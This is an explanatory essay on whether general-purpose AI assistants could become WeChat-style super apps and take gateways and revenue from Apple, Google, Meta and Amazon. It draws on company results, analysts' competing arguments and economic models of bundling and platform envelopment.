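# Can AI assistants become consumer super apps and displace Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon?

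## What a super app is and what the four incumbents control

A super app combines its own core services, usually messaging and payment, with many services that other companies run. The standard example is WeChat, which the Chinese company Tencent released in 2011 as a messenger. In March 2026, WeChat and Weixin, its version for mainland China, had about 1.4 billion monthly users combined. People use the app to message friends, pay in shops, settle bills, register at a hospital and play games.

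Outside companies provide many of these services through mini programs, which are small apps that run inside a super app without separate installation. A shopper at a supermarket till can scan a code with WeChat, open the supermarket's mini program and pay from the WeChat wallet. The supermarket writes its mini program in Tencent's own variants of the usual web languages, so the program works only inside WeChat. Tencent also supplies the payment system and sets the rules.

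General-purpose AI assistants have raised the question of whether a super app could take hold in countries where none has. These assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are products that consumers address in ordinary language. An assistant that carries out tasks for the user, such as booking or buying, is also an agent. If it ordered the shopping, booked the train and paid for both, it would do much of what WeChat does, but the user would talk to it instead of choosing from a menu of mini programs. It would also become a gateway, a product where consumers begin a task and which therefore influences what they see and choose next. The four incumbents, Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, now control many of these gateways.

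A super app keeps the user from the first request through to the payment. Some of what the incumbents control resembles a super app but does not do this. An app store distributes separate programs. Once a user has installed a grocer's app, they open it directly and sign in and deal with the grocer there, even if the store still collects a commission on some payments. An operating system runs beneath the apps. iOS on Apple's phones and Google's Android on most other phones start every program and control its access to the camera, notifications and other apps. WeChat runs on both and depends on them. A search engine sends users to other sites and earns money when they click on an advertisement. Google owns an operating system, an app store and a search engine but has no super app in this sense, because its users pass from one company's app or site to another's between the request and the payment.

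### What each company controls and earns

All four companies reported results for July to September 2026. The totals for Apple (2026), Meta (2026) and Amazon (2026) come from their own releases. *Apple Q4 financials* (Evans, 2026) splits Apple's sales by product, and *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves* (Rijo, 2026) takes Amazon's advertising revenue from the company's supplementary figures. The numbers for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Meta's advertising revenue comes from Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

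| Company | What it controls | How it earns from it | Revenue, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | The iPhone, its operating system and the App Store | Sales of devices; commissions, subscriptions and other services | $114.5bn, including iPhone $57.6bn and Services $31.6bn |
| Google (Alphabet) | Google Search, Android and the Chrome browser | Mainly advertising; also cloud computing | $127.6bn, including "Search and other" $63.4bn and Cloud $30.7bn |
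| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and the social connections on them | Advertising | $64.6bn, including advertising $63.1bn |
| Amazon | The marketplace, the warehouses and the delivery network | Its own retail sales, fees from independent sellers, advertising; also cloud computing | $201.9bn, including advertising $19.6bn and cloud $46.0bn |

*Apple Reports Q4 2026 Revenue of $114.5 Billion* (Voorhees, 2026) puts the iPhone's share of Apple's revenue at 50.3% and that of Services, which includes the App Store, subscriptions, payments and advertising, at 27.6%. Apple's filing for the nine months to June 27, 2026 (Apple, 2026) reports $91.7 billion of Services sales, which cost $21.8 billion to supply, and $272.6 billion of product sales, which cost $163.8 billion. Before overheads, Apple therefore kept about 76 cents of each dollar of Services sales and 40 cents of each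 dollar of product sales. Services brought in a quarter of sales and nearly two fifths of gross profit. Apple does not publish how much of this comes from the App Store.

Search brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue. Chrome is free, and its value to Google comes largely from the searches people type into its address bar. These go to Google because it is the default, the product that a device or app uses until the user picks another. Android helps Google in a similar way, on phones made mostly by other companies.

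Meta depends on advertising for nearly 98% of its revenue. It controls a network of users, which is harder to copy than software. Xinhua reported that an average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps each day in September. Messaging has strong network effects, so a messaging app becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. An assistant can draft a message very well, but the message still has to go through a service that the recipient checks.

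Advertising is 9.7% of Amazon's sales, by Rijo's figures, but that share probably understates how much the company depends on it. Sellers and brands pay Amazon to place their products where shoppers will see them. Amazon's North American and international segments, which include its shops and most of this advertising, together made $10.3 billion in operating profit in the quarter, while advertising revenue was $19.6 billion. Amazon does not publish its advertising profit, but if it keeps a little more than half of that revenue as profit, the rest of its retail business loses money.

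### Four ways to order the groceries

Whether an assistant could take over any of these positions depends in part on how it reaches the businesses that fulfill users' requests. There are four routes, which differ mainly in who has to agree. For example, a household might want milk, eggs, potatoes and its usual coffee delivered tomorrow evening for no more than $80.

The grocer can build a connector, a link that gives an assistant permitted access to a service's data or functions. The user signs in to their grocer account once, from inside the chat, and agrees to what the assistant may do there, such as read past orders and fill a basket, but not pay. When the household makes its request, the assistant searches the grocer's system for each item and gets back prices and stock. It finds the usual coffee in the order history and fills the basket. Some connectors also show a small app in the chat,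 with product pictures and buttons to change quantities. The user checks the basket and pays, often on the grocer's own page.

A connector is the closest equivalent to a mini program, with the assistant's maker in Tencent's role. The grocer has to build the connector, the assistant's maker has to approve it and the user has to grant access. Any of the three can end the arrangement. The grocer can also choose what data to share. If it shared its prices but not the order history, the assistant would have to ask the user which coffee they usually buy.

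A connector covers one grocer. A checkout protocol is a common format for purchase messages, so a merchant that adopts it once can take orders from any assistant that uses it and that the merchant accepts. Google has announced one, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes as an attempt to standardize dealings between AI products, merchants and payment providers. For the grocery order, the assistant would send the grocer a list of items, an address and a delivery slot. The grocer's system would reply with the total, including delivery and tax. Once the user approved, a payment company would give the grocer a credential valid for that order, and the grocer would pack and deliver the groceries.

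Groceries are harder to handle under such a scheme than a pair of shoes. The shop may run out of eggs, and loose potatoes have no exact price until somebody weighs them, so the messages must also cover substitutions and a final bill that differs from the quote. A purchase of this kind needs the consent of the grocer, the payment provider, the user and the assistant's maker, which decides which merchants its product will show.

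An assistant can also shop without the grocer's cooperation by operating the website as a person would. It opens the shop in a browser, reads the page or an image of it, searches for "coffee", clicks on the right packet and goes to the checkout. There it uses the household's saved login and card, or hands control back to the user for the payment. The grocer does not have to build anything, and the assistant needs only the user's permission to start. But the grocer can detect and block automated visits, or forbid them in its terms of use, and how far the law supports the grocer is disputed. The method is also fragile, since a new page layout or a pop-up window can make the assistant click on the wrong thing.

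On a phone, an assistant can also act through the operating system. Apple's App Intents and Android's AppFunctions let app developers declare actions that other software can call. A grocer's app might offer "add an item" and "repeat last week's order". The assistant calls these actions through the operating system, and the grocer's app carries them out, with the user already signed in and a card stored. The grocer has to declare the actions and the user has to allow their use, but the operating system's maker decides which assistants may call other apps' actions at all and what an assistant may read from the screen. Where the law allows, Apple could open a function to Siri, its own assistant, and keep it from ChatGPT, and Google could do the same for Gemini on Android.

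Apple and Google can therefore block the operating-system route, and neither the household nor the grocer can override them. They also have some control, though less, over the other three routes, because on a phone the assistant is itself an app that users usually install from their stores. A user who opens the assistant in a browser on a computer avoids most of this control, though the browser may well be Google's Chrome.

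None of these routes determines whether the consumer or the software chooses the coffee. Guo and colleagues distinguish assistance, in which the software draws up a short list and the consumer chooses from it, from delegation, in which the software selects one product and the consumer only approves the purchase. One service can offer both. The difference matters for Google's and Amazon's income because both companies sell places on lists that people look at. A household that approves a basket without seeing a list sees no advertisements unless the assistant's maker sells some of its own.

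### Three meanings of displacement

Displacing an incumbent can mean that it loses its gateway, that it loses the revenue that depends on that gateway, or that people stop using its product. These outcomes would harm the incumbent to very different degrees.

Suppose a household that used to search for coffee on Amazon now asks ChatGPT, which places the order with Amazon. Amazon still sells and delivers the coffee, but it has lost the gateway. Because nobody in the household sees the sponsored listings, Amazon would have to find a way to charge brands for reaching AI assistants or accept less advertising revenue. A company can also lose revenue while keeping the gateway. If Google's own AI answers gave people less reason to click on advertisements, Google would lose income even if as many people brought it their questions as before.

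Some of the four seem unlikely to lose users to an assistant. Someone who hands every errand to ChatGPT on an iPhone has still bought the iPhone, and Apple would lose that sale only if people came to prefer another device for talking to an assistant. Someone who leaves Meta's WhatsApp can no longer use it to reach the people who stay. Google Search looks more exposed, because a question to an assistant can replace both a search and the results page that would have carried ads. Amazon falls somewhere in between. An assistant can replace its search box but not its warehouses, although the assistant can send the order to a competitor that has its own.

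The four incumbents also offer AI assistants of their own. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had 1 billion users, according to Xinhua. Apple listed an "all-new Siri AI" among its products for the holiday season. Meta has launched Muse, which can research products and buy them with the consumer's approval. Amazon even shops at other companies' stores for its customers. Guo and colleagues report that its Shop Direct program includes more than 100 million products from over 400,000 outside merchants, and that a function called Buy for Me will complete the purchase on request for tens of millions of these products.

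Any of these could become the super app, so whether super apps arise is a separate question from whether the incumbents lose their positions. ChatGPT might become a super app at Google's expense. Gemini might become one, in which case Google would keep its gateway and the loser could be Amazon, or Apple if people came to care less about which phone they carried. Consumers might also use several assistants side by side (multi-homing), so that no super app forms but Google still loses search advertising. Or people might keep asking assistants for advice but shop and pay where they do now.

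## The strategic argument and its critics

People who expect an assistant to displace the incumbents mostly make the same argument, which has five premises:

1. People bring more and more of their needs to one assistant, because it can handle many kinds of request.
2. The assistant accumulates knowledge of each user, which makes it more useful to them and raises the cost of switching to a rival.
3. Shops, travel companies and other services then have to make themselves available through the assistant, because their customers are there.
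4. The assistant largely determines which service gets each customer.
5. Its maker charges the services for this, through fees and advertising.

An incumbent could suffer even if only part of this argument is true. Google can lose searches to ChatGPT even if no shop has built a connector. But ChatGPT becomes a super app only if other companies offer their services through it, and OpenAI profits from those services only if it can charge the companies.

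Brian Balfour, in *The Next Great Distribution Shift* (2025), gives one of the fullest versions of the strategic argument. He argues that Facebook, Apple, Google and LinkedIn went through the same cycle. Each worked out what would keep its users from leaving, opened its platform to outside companies that could provide it, and later restricted or charged those companies. In 2007, for example, Facebook let developers build apps on its network, spread them through users' friends and keep all the revenue. Facebook grew from 25 million users to 250 million in two years. It then limited the apps' access to users, made its own payment system compulsory and took 30% of each transaction.

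Balfour gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of being the next such platform and expected it to start charging services within about eighteen months. He thought companies would all join even though they could foresee the charges. Each might be better off if none joined, but a company that stays out while its competitor joins risks losing customers.

Balfour's examples are all platforms that succeeded, so they show how winners treated the companies that depended on them, but not how often a company that opens itself to developers goes on to win. He acknowledges that OpenAI had already tried this twice. It shut down its plugins, and its store for customized versions of ChatGPT never brought developers the income OpenAI had promised.

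xAI (2025), Elon Musk's AI company, applied the argument to Apple in a lawsuit against Apple and OpenAI. If people can message, pay, shop and find entertainment in a super app that works on any phone, they have less reason to pay for an iPhone. xAI's complaint also cites a worry expressed by Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, that AI might do to the iPhone what the iPhone did to Nokia. xAI was building a super app itself and had a legal interest in showing that Apple feared one, so its complaint is better evidence of the argument than of its truth.

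### OpenAI's plan for a "super-assistant"

OpenAI had been planning along these lines since at least late 2024. Its internal document "ChatGPT: H1 2025 Strategy" became public through the US government's antitrust case over Google's search monopoly. The Justice Department's exhibit list for *U.S. and Plaintiff States v. Google LLC* (2025) gives the document's date as December 2, 2024. The department posted the document the following April. Much of the text is blacked out.

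OpenAI wrote that it would begin turning ChatGPT into a "super-assistant" in the first half of 2025. The passages published in 9to5Mac's *Court documents reveal OpenAI is coming for your iPhone* (2025) describe a personalized product that people can reach anywhere, including by phone, email and inside other companies' products such as Siri. It would have broad skills for tedious tasks, such as planning a vacation, buying gifts or finding a lawyer, and deep skills for things most people cannot do, starting with coding.

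According to The Decoder's *OpenAI sees human interaction as a competitor to ChatGPT's super assistant ambitions* (2025), OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to be people's interface to the internet, and wrote that this would require a search index and the ability to act on websites. It did not want to call this super-assistant a search engine, a browser or an operating system. Such an assistant would be a gateway, but it would not have to be a super app, because it could complete tasks on other companies' websites without hosting any of their services.

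The timing depended on the models, and OpenAI thought its newest ones, such as o3, were finally good enough to carry out tasks reliably. This was probably too optimistic. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reports that when the site tested the agent in OpenAI's own browser in 2025, tasks tended to stop after a few minutes.

OpenAI named Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI as competitors. It also counted search engines, browsers and even conversations with real people as competitors in what it called the "broader game". It considered one company the biggest threat for 2025, but the name is blacked out. The reason, which is still readable, is that this company could build the same functions into its existing products without endangering its own business, a risk Google would face. Laptop Mag concluded from the width of the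 redaction that the name must be Meta (*An internal OpenAI doc reveals exactly how ChatGPT may become your "super-assistant"*, 2025). SISTRIX also guessed Meta (*AI search is not the same as AI search*), while The Decoder guessed xAI. Meta seems more likely, given how many people use its apps. Whichever it was, OpenAI was more worried about a rival's existing products than about a better model.

OpenAI also wanted users to be able to make ChatGPT the default assistant on iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. It said that companies should not push their own assistants without offering fair alternatives, and that Google, Apple and Microsoft should let people choose their search engine and should open their search indexes to other assistants. OpenAI has since asked the UK's Competition and Markets Authority to list ChatGPT among the search engines that Android and Chrome users can choose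 from, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants UK regulators to treat ChatGPT as a Google Search alternative* (2026).

A company would ask regulators for such rules whether or not it needed them. But OpenAI expressed the same concern about incumbents' distribution in a confidential plan, which suggests that it did not expect a popular product to be enough. It planned two "moats", or lasting protections against competitors, but the explanation of how it would build them is blacked out, so it is unclear what OpenAI expected to keep users loyal.

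OpenAI wrote that one of its advantages was not relying on advertising, which left it freer in what it could build. It has since lost that advantage, because by February 2026 it had an advertising project.

### Thompson: developers follow users

In October 2025 OpenAI let outside companies offer small apps inside ChatGPT. In a demonstration, an employee asked for homes for sale in Pittsburgh, and the property site Zillow supplied an interactive map in the chat. The next day the analyst Ben Thompson argued in his newsletter, *Stratechery* (2025), that OpenAI was trying to become the Windows of AI.

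His comparison begins with DOS, the operating system that came before Windows. Around 1980, IBM was in a hurry to sell a personal computer and took its operating system from Microsoft, then a small company. Businesses bought the machine because they trusted IBM, and developers wrote programs for DOS because businesses had it. The Macintosh, which Apple released in 1984, was much easier to use, but the programs people needed ran on DOS. Microsoft took about ten years to come close to the Mac's ease of use and kept its position throughout.

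Thompson concludes that a company first needs a product that huge numbers of people use, and then it gets developers "for free". ChatGPT already had the users. Someone who does everything in ChatGPT will not find a travel company that is missing from it, so the company will build an app for ChatGPT at its own expense and do the work of turning visits into bookings. OpenAI does not have to build a travel service or persuade anyone that the arrangement is fair.

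Thompson thinks the same power extends to suppliers. Because IBM controlled the demand, it was able to make Intel license its processor design to a second manufacturer, AMD. OpenAI had just agreed to buy chips from AMD as well as from Nvidia. In this comparison, Google is like Apple because it has its own chips, data centers, models and products.

But the history also suggests that existing distribution matters more than popularity. IBM attracted the first DOS users, and Microsoft's software came with the machine. Thompson replies that no company now dominates business computing as IBM did, so a new platform has to begin as a hugely popular product. That may be right about offices, but Apple and Google have something close to IBM's old position on phones.

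### Evans: what would make anyone stay?

In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), the analyst Benedict Evans rejects the comparison with Windows. Microsoft could get consumers, developers and businesses to use its systems more than anyone else's, regardless of what those systems did, because users needed the programs written for Windows and developers needed the users. Evans sees no similar dependence that would let OpenAI do the same.

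Evans argues that about half a dozen organizations have models of roughly equal ability and overtake one another every few weeks. He made the same judgment in July, after OpenAI's new models had caught up with Anthropic's (Evans, 2026). He says this could change if models learned continuously from their users, because the most popular assistant might then improve faster than the others. Without a change like that, he expects brand and distribution to decide which assistant people use.

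He also doubts that people are using ChatGPT for more and more of their needs, and calls its use "a mile wide but an inch deep". By his account of OpenAI's figures, 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day on average. That is low for a product meant to replace other ways of using a computer, although these users could still be making a short visit every day.

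Balfour agrees that depth of use matters more than the number of users, but he thinks ChatGPT has that depth, citing data that its customers kept coming back at a higher rate than its rivals' customers did. High retention is compatible with light use, however, since someone who asks one question a week for a year counts as retained. To settle the matter, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or two and see whether they bring new kinds of tasks to the assistant, particularly errands they used to begin on Google or Amazon. More use for the same tasks, such as homework, would be weak evidence of depth.

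Balfour expects people to stay with an assistant mainly because of its memory. A common standard such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol can let any assistant connect to a user's files and services, but it does not transfer what one assistant has learned from years of conversation. Evans replies that memory makes switching harder but does not create a network effect. One person's history with ChatGPT, unlike their presence on WhatsApp, does not make the service more useful to their friends, so a competitor can win users one at a time, starting with the many who have little history to lose.

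OpenAI has also been cautious about using this advantage. When it released a product in July 2026 for carrying out tasks, it decided after some internal debate not to draw heavily on what it knew about users unless they asked, according to Big Technology's *OpenAI's Plans For Its New ChatGPT Superapp* (2026).

One way to test whether an assistant's memory keeps users from leaving would be to let some of them move their history to a rival, then see whether they leave more often than equally heavy users who can't. This would be better evidence than showing that long-standing users rarely leave, because satisfied users stay longer anyway.

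Evans disputes the claim that services must come to the assistant. He argues that companies do not want to be "someone else's dumb API call", meaning a function that another company's software uses while the customer deals only with that software. He says that Instacart, the grocery delivery company, makes all of its profit from advertisements. If a household orders through ChatGPT, Instacart may do the same work without being able to show that household any ads. Companies also know that real purchases are full of exceptions, which a simple common interface handles badly.

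Evans also objects that a company willing to join one assistant can join all of them. He expects this to take much less code than writing separate apps for iPhones and Android phones, and AI can write much of it. Balfour thinks developers are short of time and will put their effort into the largest assistant first.

If Evans is right that companies are reluctant to join, no assistant will offer enough services to be a super app. If companies join every assistant, there could be several super apps with much the same services. A large company that stays out of ChatGPT while its competitors join would provide a test. If it keeps its customers, Thompson and Balfour are wrong about the pressure to join. If it loses them and then joins, the next question is whether it offers the same connector to Gemini and the other assistants.

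But companies that join every assistant could still depend on each one. Most large companies make apps for both iPhones and Android phones, and Apple still charges commissions because iPhone owners usually have no other phone. Similarly, if each person uses only one assistant, a shop that wants to reach ChatGPT's users has to accept OpenAI's terms, even if it also sells through Gemini. Evans's case against OpenAI's power therefore depends more on how easily consumers can switch than on how easily developers can.

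Evans accepts that a company would gain power if it controlled the standards through which assistants and services interact. How much power would depend partly on what people ask for. If someone asks ChatGPT to book a particular hotel, the assistant only saves them some typing, but if they ask for a quiet hotel near the station, it can influence which one they choose. OpenAI could measure this influence by changing the order in which it presents hotels to some users and comparing the bookings. If the order made a large difference, hotels would pay for a better position.

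The assistant may still be unable to charge merchants, because they could stop paying once a rival assistant offers similar customers for less. Evans thinks AI models may become a commodity sold at little more than the cost of running them, in which case the profit would go to whatever people build on top. Even if merchants keep paying, the incumbents lose revenue only if the money comes out of what merchants now spend on Google's and Amazon's advertisements. It could instead be additional spending or come from somewhere else.

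### The super app OpenAI announced in 2026

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was about to rebuild ChatGPT as a "superapp". The plan was to redesign the website and mobile app and add coding tools, image generation and apps from partners such as Canva and Booking.com, according to *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026). OpenAI's leaders believed the future lay in agents that carry out tasks such as booking travel. Thibault Sottiaux, who was in charge of the product, described the goal as a personal agent for "everything in your life", according to Digital Trends (2026).

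The commercial reasons had more to do with work. OpenAI was preparing to go public and wanted to compete better with Anthropic. Its 2 million business customers brought in about 40% of its revenue, a share that could reach half by year-end. Codex, its coding tool, had more than 5 million weekly users. OpenAI had set aside some consumer projects, including a video generator less than a year old.

Combining Codex with ChatGPT also puts OpenAI's paid coding and work tools in front of people who came for the free chatbot. Evans estimates that only 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, so even a small rise in that share would bring in a lot of money. The extra revenue was probably part of the plan's appeal, though the reasons Goria reports are the move to agents and competition with Anthropic.

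OpenAI's new app is probably not a consumer super app like WeChat. In the reported plan, only the partner apps resemble WeChat's mini programs, and the rest is mostly OpenAI's own products in one place. Sottiaux said that Codex would largely power the new app, according to *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* (2026). When OpenAI released a first version in July, its app lead told Big Technology that the app's uses included editing videos, making spreadsheets and writing software.

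Other companies used the term in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Microsoft was planning a "super app" that would combine the consumer and business versions of Copilot and add an agent for work tasks. The term's popularity in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Western technology companies are about to build their own WeChat.

People could still come to book their vacations in an app they learned to use at work, but M.G. Siegler (2026) doubts this in *The Age of the "Super App"*. He thinks Western consumers have preferred simple, single-purpose apps, and that adding work tools to a popular consumer product tends to make it complicated. If he is right, OpenAI's plan could improve ChatGPT as a business but make it less likely to become a consumer super app.

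### Siegler: the incumbents already have the users

In *Apple Wins Consumer AI By Default* (2026), Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, also argues that an incumbent will win. He published it the day after Apple presented its new assistant, Siri AI, in June. He saw little new in the presentation but argued that this did not matter, because iPhone owners can hold down a button and speak to Siri without having to find, install or open an app. Siri can also use what is on the phone and on the screen in ways that Apple does not allow other assistants to match. Apple did not need to build a leading model from scratch, since it based its own on Google's Gemini.

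Siegler expects many iPhone owners to use Siri for perhaps 80% of what they want from AI and go elsewhere for the rest. That would leave room for ChatGPT as a specialist product, but not as the place where people start. A month later, in *Super Apps Last All Summer Long* (Siegler, 2026), he wrote that OpenAI risked losing its consumer lead to Meta or Apple, and that Google had the most places to put an assistant.

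Apple can also limit what its competitors do on the iPhone. When OpenAI introduced apps in ChatGPT, Semafor (2025) warned that Apple might treat them as forbidden "apps within an app". Apple's rules do allow small programs of this kind (AppleInsider, 2026), but a third-party agent on an iPhone generally cannot act across other apps on its own.

Siegler based his forecast on a recorded demonstration, and he repeatedly adds "if it works". He has reason to be cautious, because Apple had promised similar features two years earlier and failed to deliver them. Siri had also been preinstalled on every iPhone for more than a decade, but that same advantage did little to help it against ChatGPT, which was far better and gained hundreds of millions of users.

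Siegler's argument therefore depends on Evans being right that assistants are becoming hard to tell apart. If they are, convenience can decide which one people use, and Evans cites the rapid gains of Gemini and Meta AI as a sign that it already does. Balfour argues instead that the incumbents' larger reach does not matter as long as people return to ChatGPT so much more often. The arrival of Siri AI makes it possible to test the two claims. If people who used ChatGPT every day on an iPhone move their ordinary requests to Siri, and similar people on phones without Siri AI keep using ChatGPT for theirs, Siegler is right about the power of the default.

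Evans accepts that distribution can win the market but doubts that the winner will gain much. Microsoft used its control of Windows to defeat Netscape, the early leader in web browsers, and for some years most people reached the internet through Microsoft's browser. But companies such as Google and Amazon, whose sites people visited through that browser, made the money.

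## Economic models of bundling, switching and shopping agents

Microsoft beat Netscape by bundling its browser with Windows, supplying the two as one package. A super app is also a bundle, as is an iPhone that comes with Siri. Economists have modeled when a bundle earns more than its products would separately, when it can hold off a rival, and how much better a rival must be before users switch. They built most of these models long before ChatGPT, so the models fit AI assistants only loosely in places.

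### Why a large bundle can earn more than its parts

*Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) studies a company that sells many digital products and has no competitors. Suppose a product costs nothing to copy and people's valuations of it are spread evenly between $0 and $1. At a price of p dollars, a share 1 − p of people will buy it, so the company earns p(1 − p) per potential customer. The best price is 50 cents, at which half the people buy and the company earns 25 cents per potential customer. The average person values the product at 50 cents, so the company collects only half of what it is worth, because some buyers would have paid more and people who value it at less than 50 cents don't buy it.

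Now the company adds a second product and sells only the pair. People's valuations of the second product have the same range as their valuations of the first but are independent of them. Few people value both products highly or both very little, so valuations of the pair cluster around $1. At a price p of up to $1, the share of people who refuse is p²/2, because they refuse when their two valuations add up to less than p. The company earns p(1 − p²/2) per person, which is highest at a price of about 82 cents. At that price, two thirds of people buy, and the company earns 54 cents per person, or 27 cents per product.

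That gain is small, but it grows with the bundle. As products are added, each person's average valuation gets closer to 50 cents, so the company can charge a little less than that per product and sell to almost everyone, without knowing which products each person likes. With 20 products, it earns about 38 cents on each. With 100, Bakos and Brynjolfsson's formula guarantees at least 79% of the full value, or about 40 cents each, and the figure approaches 50 cents as more are added.

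A general-purpose assistant looks like a good candidate for bundling, because a single price can suit both a subscriber who wants help with a tax form and one who wants a vacation plan. But bundling evens out subscribers' valuations only if people who value one function highly do not also tend to value the others highly. If people who use an assistant for work would pay more for everything in it, they will value the whole bundle far more than casual users do, however many functions it has. Bakos and Brynjolfsson suggest selling a different bundle to each group, roughly as assistant makers do with their business and consumer plans.

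People also have limited time and money, so each new function adds less value than the one before, and the bundle's total value levels off. A component that some people dislike can cancel the gain from bundling. Bakos and Brynjolfsson give advertisements as an example, which is a problem for an assistant that funds its free version with ads.

### When every use costs money

If each product costs the company c dollars to supply, the best price for a product sold separately is (1 + c)/2. At that price, a share (1 − c)/2 of people buy, and the profit is (1 − c)²/4 per person. A very large bundle earns about 0.5 − c per product per person. The two profits are equal when c is about 41 cents, and above that the company earns more by selling its products separately. For a bundle of two, the threshold is only about 14 cents.

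This matters for assistants because each request has an inference cost, the computing cost of running a trained AI model. Copying a song for another listener costs almost nothing, but an agent that spends ten minutes comparing flights uses computing power every time.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson considered a somewhat different cost, which is what the company pays to supply every product in the bundle, including those the customer never uses. Because of this cost, they thought large bundles would rarely work for physical goods. If 99% of people have no use for a product and the rest value it at 50 cents on average, its average value across everyone is half a cent. They calculated that bundling such a product is a mistake if it costs more than 0.41 cents to supply, though the same arithmetic as above gives a limit of about 0.25 cents. An assistant's maker pays almost nothing for a function that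 a subscriber ignores, so it can include thousands of rarely used ones.

Under a flat subscription price, each extra request is free to the user, so people will make requests that are worth less to them than the computing costs the company. If a request costs 20 cents and valuations range evenly up to $1, a fifth of requests are worth less than they cost. The company can avoid this waste by charging users the cost of each request, c, on top of a subscription. People then make only the requests worth more than c to them, and the subscription can collect nearly all of the remaining value, which is (1 − c)²/2 per product. This is twice the profit from selling each product separately, for any c below $1.

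The table gives the profit in cents per product and potential customer.

| Cost per use | Separate sale | Large bundle at a flat price | Large bundle with a subscription and a charge per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 16 | 30 | 32 |
| 41 | 9 | 9 | 17 |
| 45 | 8 | 5 | 15 |

So a bundle can be profitable despite a high inference cost, but not if it offers unlimited use at one price. Usage limits and paid credits are cruder ways of managing that cost. They also work against a super app, because people who have to think about the cost of each errand are less likely to bring every small one to the assistant.

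A company can also bundle the functions that are cheap to provide and sell the expensive ones separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson point out that cable companies included hundreds of films in a subscription but charged extra for prize fights, because a few people would pay a great deal for a fight. A high cost per use is also a reason to charge separately.

### How a bundle keeps a rival out

All of this assumes a company without competitors. Nalebuff (2004), in *Bundling as an Entry Barrier*, finds that bundling helps a company most when a rival enters with only one product, and that the extra revenue from averaging people's valuations is small by comparison.

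Suppose an established company sells products A and B for 50 cents each, with the same even spread of valuations and no costs. An entrant offers an exact copy of B for slightly less. Everyone who values B at more than 50 cents buys the copy, so the entrant sells to half the market and earns almost 25 cents per potential customer. The established company is left with only the 25 cents per potential customer it earns on A.

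If the established company sells A and B only as a pair, for $1, anyone who buys the entrant's copy of B instead saves 50 cents but gives up A. The entrant therefore wins only people who value B at more than 50 cents and A at less than 50 cents. They make up a quarter of the market, so the entrant earns about 12.5 cents per potential customer. The established company still sells the pair to 37.5% of people and earns 37.5 cents per potential customer.

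The entrant can do slightly better by cutting its price to about 33 cents, which brings in 15 cents per person. Suppose developing the copy costs 20 cents per potential customer. Entry would be profitable if the established company sold its products separately at their old prices, but not if it sold them as a bundle. The company could instead have cut the price of B alone, but it would have given up its own income from B. Nalebuff stresses that a bundle lets it defend both products without setting a low price for each.

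But if everyone values the entrant's version of B at 25 cents more than the original, and it still costs 50 cents, the entrant wins 56% of the market even against the bundle. So a bundle protects a company from a rival that is as good or slightly better, but much less from one that is far better. Siri's failure to stop people from using ChatGPT is consistent with this.

An assistant's maker can also use bundling against smaller companies. Someone whose ChatGPT subscription includes image generation will pay a separate image company only for the difference in quality. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1998) found in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* that a bundler can enter a market and even drive out the company already there. They add that single-product companies may have less reason to create new markets, since a bundler could take much of the profit.

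The results of these models depend largely on prices, but many assistants are free. An iPhone owner can install ChatGPT alongside Siri without giving anything up, so Apple's bundle can hold ChatGPT back only if people don't bother to open a second app, or if Apple lets Siri do things on the phone that ChatGPT can't. Neither Nalebuff nor Bakos and Brynjolfsson modeled those effects.

### Platform envelopment

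A platform that connects many users is usually hard to attack, because users who leave lose touch with the others. An entrant therefore normally needs a far better product. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007) describes how a company can enter without one, by bundling the platform's function with its own product and relying on the users it already shares with that platform.

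The main example is RealNetworks, which had more than 90% of the streaming audio and video market in 1998. It gave the public its player for free and charged companies for the server software they used to broadcast. Microsoft included a player in Windows and server software in the version of Windows that those companies used, both at no extra cost. Microsoft's software had no major advantage over Real's, but Real rapidly lost market share.

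Eisenmann and colleagues compare what a user gets from each choice. Someone who uses the target's product will switch to the bundle if

value of bundle − price of bundle − switching cost > value of old product − price of old product

The bundle includes the attacker's original product, so people who want that product anyway have little reason to keep the target's. As they leave, the network effects that used to protect the target start to drive users away, because its network becomes less valuable to those who stay and more of them switch to the bundle.

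The attack works best when most of the target's users also use the attacker's product. When the two products do similar jobs in different ways, Eisenmann and colleagues think the attacker also needs large savings from shared components. Few people will pay much extra for a second way of doing the same thing, so the bundle has to be cheap.

An assistant and a search engine are products of this kind, and OpenAI and Google both have these savings. OpenAI, the attacker in search, can use one model to answer questions, compare products and fill in forms, so adding search or shopping to ChatGPT costs little to build, though each use costs something. Google, the attacker in assistants, can put Gemini into Search, Android and Chrome, which already have users.

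Eisenmann and colleagues warn that an attack may be unprofitable if the target can respond with a similar bundle, because competition between two bundles can be exceptionally fierce. That risk has not deterred either company. If competition is that fierce, consumers will get a lot for little money, and the winner may earn less than the monopolist in the earlier examples.

The incumbents have stronger products to build bundles around. People can't easily replace an iPhone that is tied to their other Apple devices, or a WhatsApp account that connects them to their contacts. OpenAI has to build its bundle around ChatGPT, which is easier to replace if Evans is right about rival models.

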